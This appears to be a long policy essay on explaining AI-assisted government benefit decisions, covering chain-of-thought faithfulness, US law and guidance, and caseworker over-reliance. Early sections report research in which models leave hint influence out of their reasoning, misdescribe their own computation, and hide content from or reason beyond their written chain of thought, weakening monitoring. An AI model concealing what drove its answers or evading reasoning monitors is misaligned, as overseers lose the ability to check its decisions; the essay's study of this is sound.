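A chain of thought is faithful if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. It has a better chance of being faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because the model generates it first and can use it to work out the answer. But the model can also rely on computation that it never writes down.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains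 of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an official should not take a long, detailed account as a sign of reliability.

Young applied the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with an answer its user appears to favor. A caseworker's opinion in a file could influence a model in a similar way. These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

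The most important result for an agency may be the difference between the reasoning and the final answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though final answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, a draft letter is part of the final answer, so it is more likely than the reasoning to omit what influenced the result.

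The official may not be able to read the reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return summaries instead of the original text. Anthropic offers both full and summarized reasoning, but its Fable and Mythos models omit reasoning by default. Even if the original reasoning is faithful, a summary of it might not be, and an agency that receives only the summary can't compare the two.

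*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. Tests that use such hints could exaggerate the problem, since real files do not contain them. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model answers "yes" to two contradictory questions and gives different reasoning for each. An agency could test for this by asking in one run whether a claimant meets the conditions for a benefit, and in another whether she fails to meet them.

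### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Researchers have treated a model's readable reasoning, or chain of thought, as valuable but possibly temporary. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reading the chain of thought was effective at detecting misbehavior, but warned that further scaling might make it less so.

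Later evidence supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

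In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a broader set of tasks, put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Neither estimate shows how much unwritten reasoning the model would do on a benefits file. But a model that can reason this much without writing could reach a recommendation by steps that its chain of thought leaves out.

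AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to omit the content, the test does not show how often they do so in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines what affects how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models became better at reasoning without writing as the underlying models became better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Their control over what they write could increase with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, or with training on text generated by other models. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities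 imperfect proxies for how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

Developers may be able to counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose earlier training had made it harder, and also in models that had not had such training. An agency that buys a finished model would depend on the vendor to do this. It would also need to repeat its own tests after each upgrade, because a newer model may give better recommendations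 with less informative reasoning.

### Measuring activity inside the model

A language model produces its output by computing very large sets of numbers, which researchers can record if they have access to the model. They can then, for example, train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular property in those numbers. Young cites research that used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the chain of thought. Probes might therefore reveal some of what the text leaves out.

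A probe can detect only the property its developers chose. Finding information inside a model also does not prove that the model used it. To show that it did, researchers have to alter the internal activity and see whether the output changes. An explanation of an output based on the model's internal activity is faithful if these alterations have the effects the explanation predicts.

Researchers can also trace some of the steps behind a single output. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation was plausible, and the method gives the right sum, but it did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

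The team reported that understanding the traces took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. AI assistance may have reduced the time since then. But a benefits file can contain thousands of words, and an agency that needed hours of a specialist's time for each refusal could examine only a small sample. It would also need access to the model's internals, which commercial vendors generally do not provide. So for most agencies, changing the file and running the model again is a more realistic way to test an explanation.

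### When the model drafts the reasons

The documented government uses mostly involve drafting accounts of events or legal documents. Harris (2025), in *AI in Government & what happens without explainability*, a presentation on the Colorado legislature's website, collects several from news reports:

- The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida used Draft One, a tool based on a variation of ChatGPT, to generate more than 3,000 police reports between December 2024 and March 2025.
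- A federal judge described body-camera footage in which an immigration agent asked ChatGPT to compile a narrative. She also noted discrepancies between official accounts and the footage.
- Two other federal judges admitted that their offices had used AI to draft court documents, which contained false quotations and fictional litigants.

These examples raise the same problem as a benefit refusal. Draft One works only from the dialogue that a body camera records. If an officer stopped someone because of something the officer saw but did not mention aloud, that dialogue does not contain the reason for the stop. Any reason in the draft would have to come from the officer's additions or the model's guesswork.

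Suppose the housing agency's model recommends a refusal and drafts a letter stating that the claimant's income exceeded the limit in March. This may be a correct legal ground even if the caseworker's remark that the claimant "seemed evasive" prompted the recommendation. The agency could run the file several times with the remark and several times without it, to allow for random variation. If the model recommends refusal much less often without the remark, the letter has left out part of the reason for the recommendation.

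Whether the omission matters depends on the rule and on what the official does. Suppose the rule sets a fixed income limit. If the official checks the payslips and finds that the claimant was over the limit, the official has a sound reason to refuse her. The letter then accurately states the official's reason, whatever led the model to suggest it. If the official signs without checking, the letter presents a finding that nobody has made.

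The omission matters more when the rule calls for judgment, for example about whether losing a benefit would cause hardship. The same file might support a well-reasoned refusal or a well-reasoned approval, and the official sees only the one the model drafted. If the caseworker's remark tips the model toward refusal, claimants with such remarks in their files will be refused more often, even though an official has found every letter reasonable. The agency could detect this pattern only by comparing the results for files with and without the remark.

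Summaries can have a similar effect. Harris lists summarizing documents as a low-risk use of AI in government and analysis that influences decisions as a high-risk one, but summarizing a case file may fall into both categories. If the model leaves out an employer's letter explaining a one-off payment, an official who reads only the summary may approve a refusal that the full file would not support.

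An agency can avoid part of the problem by having the official read the file and record a decision and the reasons for it before the model drafts anything. The official can then check the model's letter against those notes, and nobody has to work out why the model would have refused the claim. This saves less time than the agency hoped, since someone still has to read the file.

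## What does "to the extent practicable" oblige an agency to do?

The phrase "to the extent practicable" excuses an agency from what it cannot reasonably do, but the agency must still do the rest. An agency may conclude that a fuller explanation is not practicable because having an official read every file would take too long, or because nobody can trace how a model arrived at a particular score. Courts have usually made agencies justify such claims.

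### How courts have read the phrase

H.R. 7532 never became law, so no court has interpreted its explainability clause. But American judges have often interpreted a similar phrase, "to the maximum extent practicable". In *Fund for Animals v. Babbitt* (1995), a federal court in Washington reviewed a government recovery plan for the grizzly bear. The Endangered Species Act required the plan to include, to the maximum extent practicable, objective and measurable criteria for taking the bear off the protected list. The court held that this imposed a clear duty to carry out the command "to the extent that it is feasible or possible". It sent the plan back to the Fish and Wildlife Service because the criteria did not address all the threats the Act lists.

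A practicability clause lets an agency cite a shortage of money, though it helps if the agency can also show how it set its priorities. The same Act requires the Service, to the maximum extent practicable, to make a first finding on a petition to protect a species within 90 days. In *Biodiversity Legal Foundation v. Babbitt* (1998), a federal appeals court let the Service postpone such findings because it was short of funds and had published a system for ranking its work. A year later, in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt*, the same court refused to accept a lack of resources as an excuse for missing a deadline that had no such qualifier.

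British workplace safety law uses the phrase "reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. He added that the employer must do this before the accident. The Board had not shown such a disproportion, and the miner's widow won.

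The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, set a looser standard in its 2019 AI principles, revised in 2024. They call for plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". The word "useful" lets an organization withhold a feasible explanation on the ground that nobody would benefit, but it also rules out some empty compliance, such as sending a claimant a list of 300 attributions. The condition does not apply to the next item in the principles, which is to give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it.

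H.R. 7532 omits the word "maximum" and requires only that applications be "sufficiently" explainable, so a court might have given agencies more leeway than the Fish and Wildlife Service got. Where a full explanation was impossible, the court would probably still have expected a partial one covering at least the system's purpose, the records it used and its known risks.

### Technical limits, cost and secrecy

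Agencies may call an explanation impracticable because nobody knows how to produce it, because it costs too much, or because they want to keep something secret, and each reason needs different evidence to support it.

An agency has the strongest technical excuse when it uses a large language model, because no current method can give a complete and faithful account of why the model recommended refusing a claim, however much the agency spends. An English court accepted a comparable excuse in *Adsett v. K and L Steelfounders* (1953), where a foundry had not installed a type of dust extractor that nobody had yet devised. But the excuse lasts only until someone finds a method, so the agency has to keep checking for one. The excuse also covers only the part of the explanation that is impossible. An agency that can query its model can nearly always correct a disputed record, run the case again and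 report whether the result changes.

Whether an explanation is practicable depends partly on how much it costs. Suppose the housing agency suspends 30,000 claims a year, and an official needs 10 minutes per claim to rerun the model and write down which records mattered. That takes 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. If 5% of the suspensions rest on a wrong record, 1,500 households a year lose payments by mistake, and many of them could use the explanation to find the error. Under the test in *Edwards*, three salaries are hardly out of proportion to that risk. Tracing a language model's internal computation for every refusal might well be out of proportion, given the hours of specialist time it takes.

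Secrecy can give an agency a reason to withhold an explanation it could provide. OMB declined requests from members of the public to make agencies publish source code and training data. Its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to public comments, cites existing limits on releasing sensitive law enforcement information, classified information, personal data and an agency's internal deliberations. Other commenters worried that documenting training data would reveal vendors' trade secrets. OMB pointed out that its memorandum called only for "sufficient descriptive information", but it kept some requirements for vendors' data because flawed training data can impair a system's performance.

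Such reasons may justify withholding source code from the public, but they do not show that an agency cannot explain a decision to the person it affects. H.R. 7532 partly reflects this difference. Its transparency purpose includes protections for trade secrets and sensitive law enforcement information, while its explainability purpose includes neither. Under a separate provision, nothing in the bill requires public disclosure of information that agencies may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. A letter to one claimant about her own file is not a public disclosure, so this provision would not obviously have excused an agency from sending it.

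### What H.R. 7532 would have required in practice

The U.S. House bill listed the practicability clause among its purposes, and courts rarely treat statements of purpose as enforceable duties. The bill's other sections would have given agencies more specific tasks.

One duty in the bill was to notify people in plain language when AI had made, or had substantively and meaningfully assisted, a determination that affected them. OMB would have issued guidance, with examples, on what the notices should contain. The bill did not require a notice to give reasons, so OMB could have asked for only a statement that the agency had used AI, or for much more.

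Agencies would also have had to adapt their appeals, as appropriate, so that an affected person could get a review "independent of" the AI system. In the housing case, a reviewer would reconsider the suspension without relying on the fraud score. But a reviewer who looked only at the same false tax record would repeat the mistake. Having the reviewer check other evidence may therefore matter more to the claimant than having the reviewer ignore the score.

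The most detailed provisions concerned AI governance charters. An agency would have needed one for each high-risk system and for any system that learned from, used or produced records about individuals. Each charter would have included:

- the system's purposes and uses, and the officials responsible for its outputs and maintenance, with their direct contact details;
- the companies or other bodies that developed it, and the contracts or grants involved;
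- the types of data used to train and test it, or a statement of why that information was unavailable;
- a list of audits, tests and risk assessments, and a description of continuing monitoring;
- a summary of how the output informs decisions, and of any related notice and appeal process.

Agencies would normally have had to publish the charter before using the system. An agency head could have waived publication, but only with OMB's advance approval and after notifying Congress and the agency's inspector general. Systems used solely for research were exempt, and agencies could have kept charters for national security systems private. The bill also required a change to federal contracting rules so that vendors would have to supply the information an agency needed for its charters, which would have left the agency little basis for blaming vendors for missing information.

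A charter would not have explained why the housing claimant scored 90, but her lawyer might have learned from it that the score used tax records matched by name, and whom to call about the score.

Every two years, inspectors general would have evaluated whether agencies had complete and current charters and followed the bill's other requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would have periodically examined how well agencies governed their AI. GAO would also have reported how well the requirements and guidance kept up with advances in technology. Those reports could have shown when an explanation that was once impossible had become practicable.

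In its report on the bill, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability argued that controls should match a system's complexity and risk. It wrote that simple workflow tools should not need the same controls as large language models with access to sensitive government data, because excessive controls would slow adoption. This is similar to the weighing in *Edwards*. The committee saw complexity as a reason for more control, whereas agencies tend to cite it as a reason they can explain less. Its argument suggests that an agency that cannot explain a complex system well should compensate with more testing, monitoring and human review.

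### White House guidance from 2023 to 2025

OMB's November 2023 draft memorandum on federal AI use would have required agencies to notify people when AI "meaningfully influences" a decision about them, and encouraged them to explain such decisions. OMB acknowledged in a footnote that explaining them was often not technically feasible.

Six specialists in law and government technology, writing in a personal capacity, objected in a letter to requiring an explanation for each AI decision (Stanford RegLab, 2023). They argued that the science of AI explanations was too weak to support such a requirement, and that agencies already had to give reasons for denying benefits. In their example, an administrative law judge explains a ruling but not the search algorithm in the legal research software. The specialists preferred disclosures about the system as a whole, which are feasible and may be better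 at revealing design flaws. They also asked OMB to limit its strictest rules to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision, instead of "a basis".

The final version of March 2024, M-24-10, used almost the same wording, "a principal basis". It required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits or a finding of fraud, and to tell them about any right to appeal. It added no new duty to explain decisions beyond agencies' existing obligations. OMB said in its response to comments that it did not prescribe the contents of notices in more detail because government decisions vary too much for a uniform rule.

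A footnote to M-24-10 contains the most useful federal account of what a practicable explanation might look like. M-24-10 said that "exact explanations of AI decisions may not be technically feasible", but that agencies should still describe the general nature of the decision, including the data behind it, the design of the AI and the wider process in which the system operates. The explanation should be technologically valid, meaningful, useful and as simple as possible, with fuller explanations for riskier decisions. "Technologically valid" seems to require that an explanation be faithful to how the system reached its decision, so an agency could simplify an explanation but not invent one.

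In its section on appeals, M-24-10 also required an agency to set up another form of human oversight if it could not offer an appeal because of law, government-wide guidance or impracticability. This is a better model than "to the extent practicable" alone, because an agency that claims the exception still has to provide a substitute.

In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, urged the Trump administration to keep the plain-language public inventories and the notices to people harmed by AI-based decisions. The following month OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept the inventories but dropped the individual notices from its minimum practices.

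M-25-21 tells agencies to update their internal policies, which "should aim to advance" models that use less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". This preference for explainable models applies when agencies choose their models, but the wording is so weak that an agency could satisfy it with a sentence in a policy document and still buy an opaque model.

The minimum practices apply to high-impact AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or access to government services. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to appeal and a chance for users and the public to give feedback. Operators must learn to interpret the output, but the practices do not require anyone to explain the output to the affected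 person.

| | H.R. 7532 (never enacted) | M-24-10 (2024, replaced) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling affected persons that AI was involved | Plain-language notice | Notice of adverse decisions | Not among the minimum practices |
| Explaining an individual decision | A purpose, "to the extent practicable" | Existing legal duties only, with advice on content | Not among the minimum practices |
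| Review of a decision | Review independent of the AI, as appropriate | Human consideration, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Exceptions | Waiver of charter publication, with OMB approval | Waivers by the agency's chief AI officer | Waivers by the agency's chief AI officer |

Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Inconvenience alone should not meet this standard. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report them to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and policy allow. But no minimum practice concerns explanation, so an agency does not need a waiver to leave its AI decisions unexplained.

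### What changed in 2026

M-25-21 was still the governing policy in autumn 2026, although agencies had begun to interpret it more narrowly. Congress had not passed a law to fill the gap. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, showed only one as enacted by early August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

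On August 27, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most uses of AI in recruitment are not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasoned that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, "evaluates the decisional logic" and adopts the result. In such cases, the minimum practices do not apply. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that an AI assessment of a job candidate can strongly affect the outcome even if a person makes the final decision. He noted that other agencies have used similar logic in their AI inventories.

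OPM's reading may nevertheless require more explanation than its critics suggest. An official can evaluate the logic behind a recommendation only if the system shows it or the official works through the evidence separately. A recruiter who sees only a candidate's score of 62 and does not read the application has not met OPM's own condition. OPM's memorandum covers hiring, but the same argument would apply to a caseworker who approves a fraud score.

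An agency also cannot reconstruct a decision without records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that using an AI platform does not in itself create federal records, but prompts and outputs may become records if, for example, an agency relies on them in making a decision. Some of these records count as "transitory" or "intermediary", and agencies may destroy them once they are no longer needed or once a later record replaces them. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported the guidance as new in August. An agency that deletes a model's draft and keeps only the signed letter may, by its own choice, make it impossible to explain later what the model contributed.

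In October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released a revised AI directive, which had taken effect in September. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this a rule with "its own off switch", with no independent review, public notice or expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. DHS would therefore presumably still have to follow M-25-21's procedure to waive one of that memorandum's minimum practices, but rules that exist only in the directive lack that protection.

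### Practicable for which model?

Whether an explanation is practicable often depends on when someone asks. Suppose the housing agency is choosing between a points table and a complex model, and its staff can open 1,000 files a month. In tests, 520 of the complex model's 1,000 highest-ranked files are fraudulent, compared with 500 for the points table. The agency buys the complex model. A year later, a claimant asks for an exact account of her score, and the agency replies that the model cannot provide one.

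That reply is true of the model the agency owns. But when it was choosing a model, the agency could have picked the points table, which would have provided an exact account of every score but detected 20 fewer frauds a month. It might still have had good reasons for its choice, because with the points table investigators would also have visited 20 more innocent households a month. The relevant question is whether the agency weighed these differences at the time. If practicability depends only on the existing model, an agency can reduce its obligations by buying a more opaque one.

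The wording of H.R. 7532 supports the earlier date. Its purposes apply to the "design, development, acquisition, use, management, and oversight" of AI, so explainability would have been a goal during procurement as well as afterwards. The principles in the 2020 executive order also apply when agencies design and acquire AI. In *Edwards*, Asquith expected the employer to do the weighing before the accident.

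Agencies have a fair argument for the later date. Many inherited systems from earlier officials under contracts that are expensive to end, and shutting down a benefits system may hurt more people than a poor explanation does. The technology may also change after purchase. For example, a vendor may replace a language model that shows its full reasoning with one that shows only a summary, a change the agency could not have foreseen in detail.

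It would be sensible to judge practicability when an agency chooses a system, and again when it renews the contract or substantially changes the system. In between, the agency would owe the best explanation its current system allows. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI, with comments from an independent reviewer and a signature from the official who accepts the risk. An agency could use the assessment to record which simpler models it tested and why it rejected them, although the memorandum does not require this.

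### How credit law answered the question

U.S. law on private lending has no practicability exception. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons. Under its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Terms.Law's *Automated decision-making and explainability* (2025), a guide for businesses, lists "your score was too low" as an insufficient explanation.

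In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers these rules, applied them to complex algorithms. It advised that a lender may not use such an algorithm if it prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defense. A lender that cannot explain a model therefore has to choose another one. The Bureau issued similar guidance in 2023.

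In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew both documents as part of a cutback covering 67 documents. It did not say that a model's complexity now excuses a lender from explaining a rejection, and the withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation. A rejected applicant can still argue that the law requires specific reasons whatever model the lender uses, but she can no longer cite the Bureau's guidance in support, and lenders may reasonably expect less enforcement.

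The duty is also less demanding than it may appear. The official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For scoring systems, it suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the passing mark. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison can change which factors rank highest. Under a similar rule, the housing agency could list "income mismatch" and "recent move" without revealing that neither alone would have triggered a suspension.

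Lenders have a firm duty under credit law to give reasons, yet they still use automated scoring widely. The comparison with agencies has limits, since lenders mostly work with tables of financial data, while agencies also handle medical records, interviews and photographs. But a rejected borrower can try another bank, whereas someone who loses a housing benefit usually has no other agency to turn to. It is therefore odd that federal AI policy requires less of agencies than credit law requires of lenders, although other laws may entitle the claimant to a statement of reasons.

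### Should an agency use a system it cannot explain?

Cynthia Rudin's proposal to use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions would remove most disputes about practicability. These models are often nearly as accurate as others on tabular records, but in the housing example some of the extra errors harm innocent people, and interpretable models are less suited to photographs or long case notes. There is therefore a good case for requiring agencies to use interpretable models unless their test results justify an alternative, but a weaker case for banning all other models.

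Others would accept post hoc explanations as long as agencies state their limits. M-24-10 took roughly this approach. Even an imperfect attribution can direct a claimant to the tax record that raised her score, which she might not find without an explanation. But a general disclaimer such as "This explanation may be incomplete" does not tell her what is missing. A useful warning would state a specific limit, for example that the figures compare her with a typical claimant and do not show what would have kept her payments going. An agency should also commit to one method in advance, because otherwise it could pick whichever explanation looks best in each case.

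The case for relying on tested performance instead starts from the weaknesses of human decisions. People often cannot say accurately what influenced them, and an official's written reasons may be a justification after the fact. Stanford RegLab's letter reports a 44% error rate for human decisions on eligibility for food assistance, and says individual notices and appeals have a poor record of correcting systematic mistakes. The letter favors comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative sample of decisions made without AI. If the AI-assisted decisions are clearly more accurate, requiring explanations that the technology cannot supply could leave more people with wrong results.

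This argument is persuasive about what an agency should measure, but it does not settle what the agency owes an individual. A system that is right in 95% of 100,000 cases still gets 5,000 wrong, and the accuracy rate does not help any of those 5,000 people show that their own decision was a mistake. Testing also requires knowing the right answers, which a fraud team learns only for the files it investigates. Although human reasoning is opaque, an official can answer questions, and a reviewer can check the official's stated reasons against the file and the law. Testing and explanation find different errors, so an agency that is weak on one needs the other more.

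The strictest view is that government should not automate what it cannot explain. This view is attractive because it puts pressure on vendors, as the Bureau's credit guidance did, and because people cannot opt out of the state's power over them. Applied literally, though, it would forbid useful and harmless tools. The Stanford RegLab letter points out that the U.S. Postal Service began adopting character-reading machines in 1965, and that nobody would benefit from a right to have a person read the digits on an envelope instead.

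Anyone can check a digit read by one of those machines by looking at the envelope, even if the neural network that read it is impossible to explain. An official who receives a fraud score of 87 has no comparable check, because the score is a prediction about facts that nobody has yet established. A workable version of the strict rule would therefore let agencies use opaque tools where an official can verify the output directly. It would also let them use an opaque score to choose which files to open, if they test it for errors and bias. But an agency could not stop someone's payments until an official had established a reason that did not depend on the score.

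## What do officials and subject-matter experts need from an explanation?

An official who must find her own reason before stopping a payment still has to decide how far to trust the score. If the housing model scores a claim at 90, she can follow the score and suspend the payments, or override it and leave them in place. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. The official over-relies on the model if she follows a wrong score, and under-relies on it if she overrides a correct one.

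Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) recounts that researchers first noticed it in cockpit crews. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka described it as a tendency to use automated cues instead of looking for information carefully.

An explanation helps the official only if it leads her to treat right and wrong scores differently. Suppose the model flags 100 claims for suspension and 80 of the flags are right. An official who follows every flag makes 80 correct decisions. If she uses her own judgment and overrides 10% of the right flags, she loses 8 correct decisions, so she must catch more than 8 of the 20 wrong flags to come out ahead. Her accuracy is:

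accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

Here p is the share of flags that are right, a is the share of right flags she follows, and o is the share of wrong flags she overrides. Suppose she reviews 100 flags, with p at 80%, a at 90% and o at 40%. Her accuracy is 80%. If an explanation then makes every flag more convincing, so that a rises to 95% and o falls to 25%, her accuracy rises to 81%. But she catches only 5 of the 20 wrong flags instead of 8, so three more innocent households lose their payments. An agency that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had helped.

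### What the official needs to know

To catch wrong flags, the official needs to know which inputs the model used for this claim, so she can compare them with the file. She also needs to know how reliable the model is for similar claims, because a model that is right about 90% of all claimants may be right about only 60% of the self-employed. Finally, she needs to know when and why it tends to fail, for example because it matches tax records by name or counts a one-off back payment as regular income. An attribution provides little of this, as the case of the false tax record showed.

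The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates for benefit recipients, published a similar but longer list in *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025). The paper recommends that benefits staff see which factors contributed to a result, how the system weighed them and why its designers thought those weights appropriate. The paper also recommends showing them the system's confidence level and what it means, known bugs, common failures and the raw data the claimant supplied.

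A caseworker who decides one claim needs different information from an expert who validates the model before the agency uses it.

| | Caseworker deciding one claim | Expert validating the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The values used for this claim, next to the original records | Where each input comes from and how often it is wrong |
| Reliability | How often such scores prove right for similar claimants | Error rates for different groups and over time |
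| Failure conditions | A warning if this claim fits a known problem | Tests that look for unknown problems |
| Power to act | Override one score | Correct, restrict or reject the model |

The LIME explanation showed that a text classifier depended on the word "Posting". This was useful to someone in the validator's position, who could decide not to use the classifier at all. A caseworker with the same explanation could only have distrusted one result at a time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that senior staff should correct the system instead of leaving caseworkers to adjust each decision.

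Caseworkers may also have to explain a model to other people. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), a survey of research on U.S. child welfare, reports that workers who use algorithms daily stress the need to explain them to each other and to policymakers. Only one study in the survey had asked such workers about their concerns and needs.

### What European and English law expects of the official

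The EU's AI Act comes close to turning this list into legal duties. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

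Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits count as high-risk under the Act. But Article 13 requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so a provider may be able to comply without separately explaining every score. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

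Under an older duty in English law, which may already apply, a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this duty in a 1976 decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A newly elected council in Tameside had decided to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them.

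Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty applies when an official signs a decision that an AI system recommended. The official should then examine the facts of the case and ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, inquiring further when the decision depends more on the system. The argument matters because the UK's statutory safeguards for solely automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. In the housing case, an official who knows that the tax record conflicts with the claim, but has never asked how the agency matches records, resembles the education secretary who knew only about the threat.

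The duty is limited because courts mostly let the authority decide what to ask, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because once an authority depends heavily on a system, the system's reliability becomes central information. If courts accept his argument, a sound validation study would probably count for more than an explanation of each score, because it tests reliability directly.

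### Do visible models help people catch mistakes?

Validation can show how often a model fails, but someone still has to recognize a failure when it occurs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an interpretable model makes this easier. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its full formula or only its predictions. With one exception, the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in behavior came from the presentation.

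In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because its formula added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who saw no formula.

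The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a note that the apartment was unusual. With the note, the gap between people who saw the formula and people who didn't almost disappeared. In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

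A caseworker's equivalent of the note about the unusual apartment is a warning that a claim fits a known failure condition. The warning takes far less time to read than a points table and directs her attention to the claim. But the agency can warn her only about problems it already knows of or can detect automatically.

### Do explanations make people over-rely on AI?

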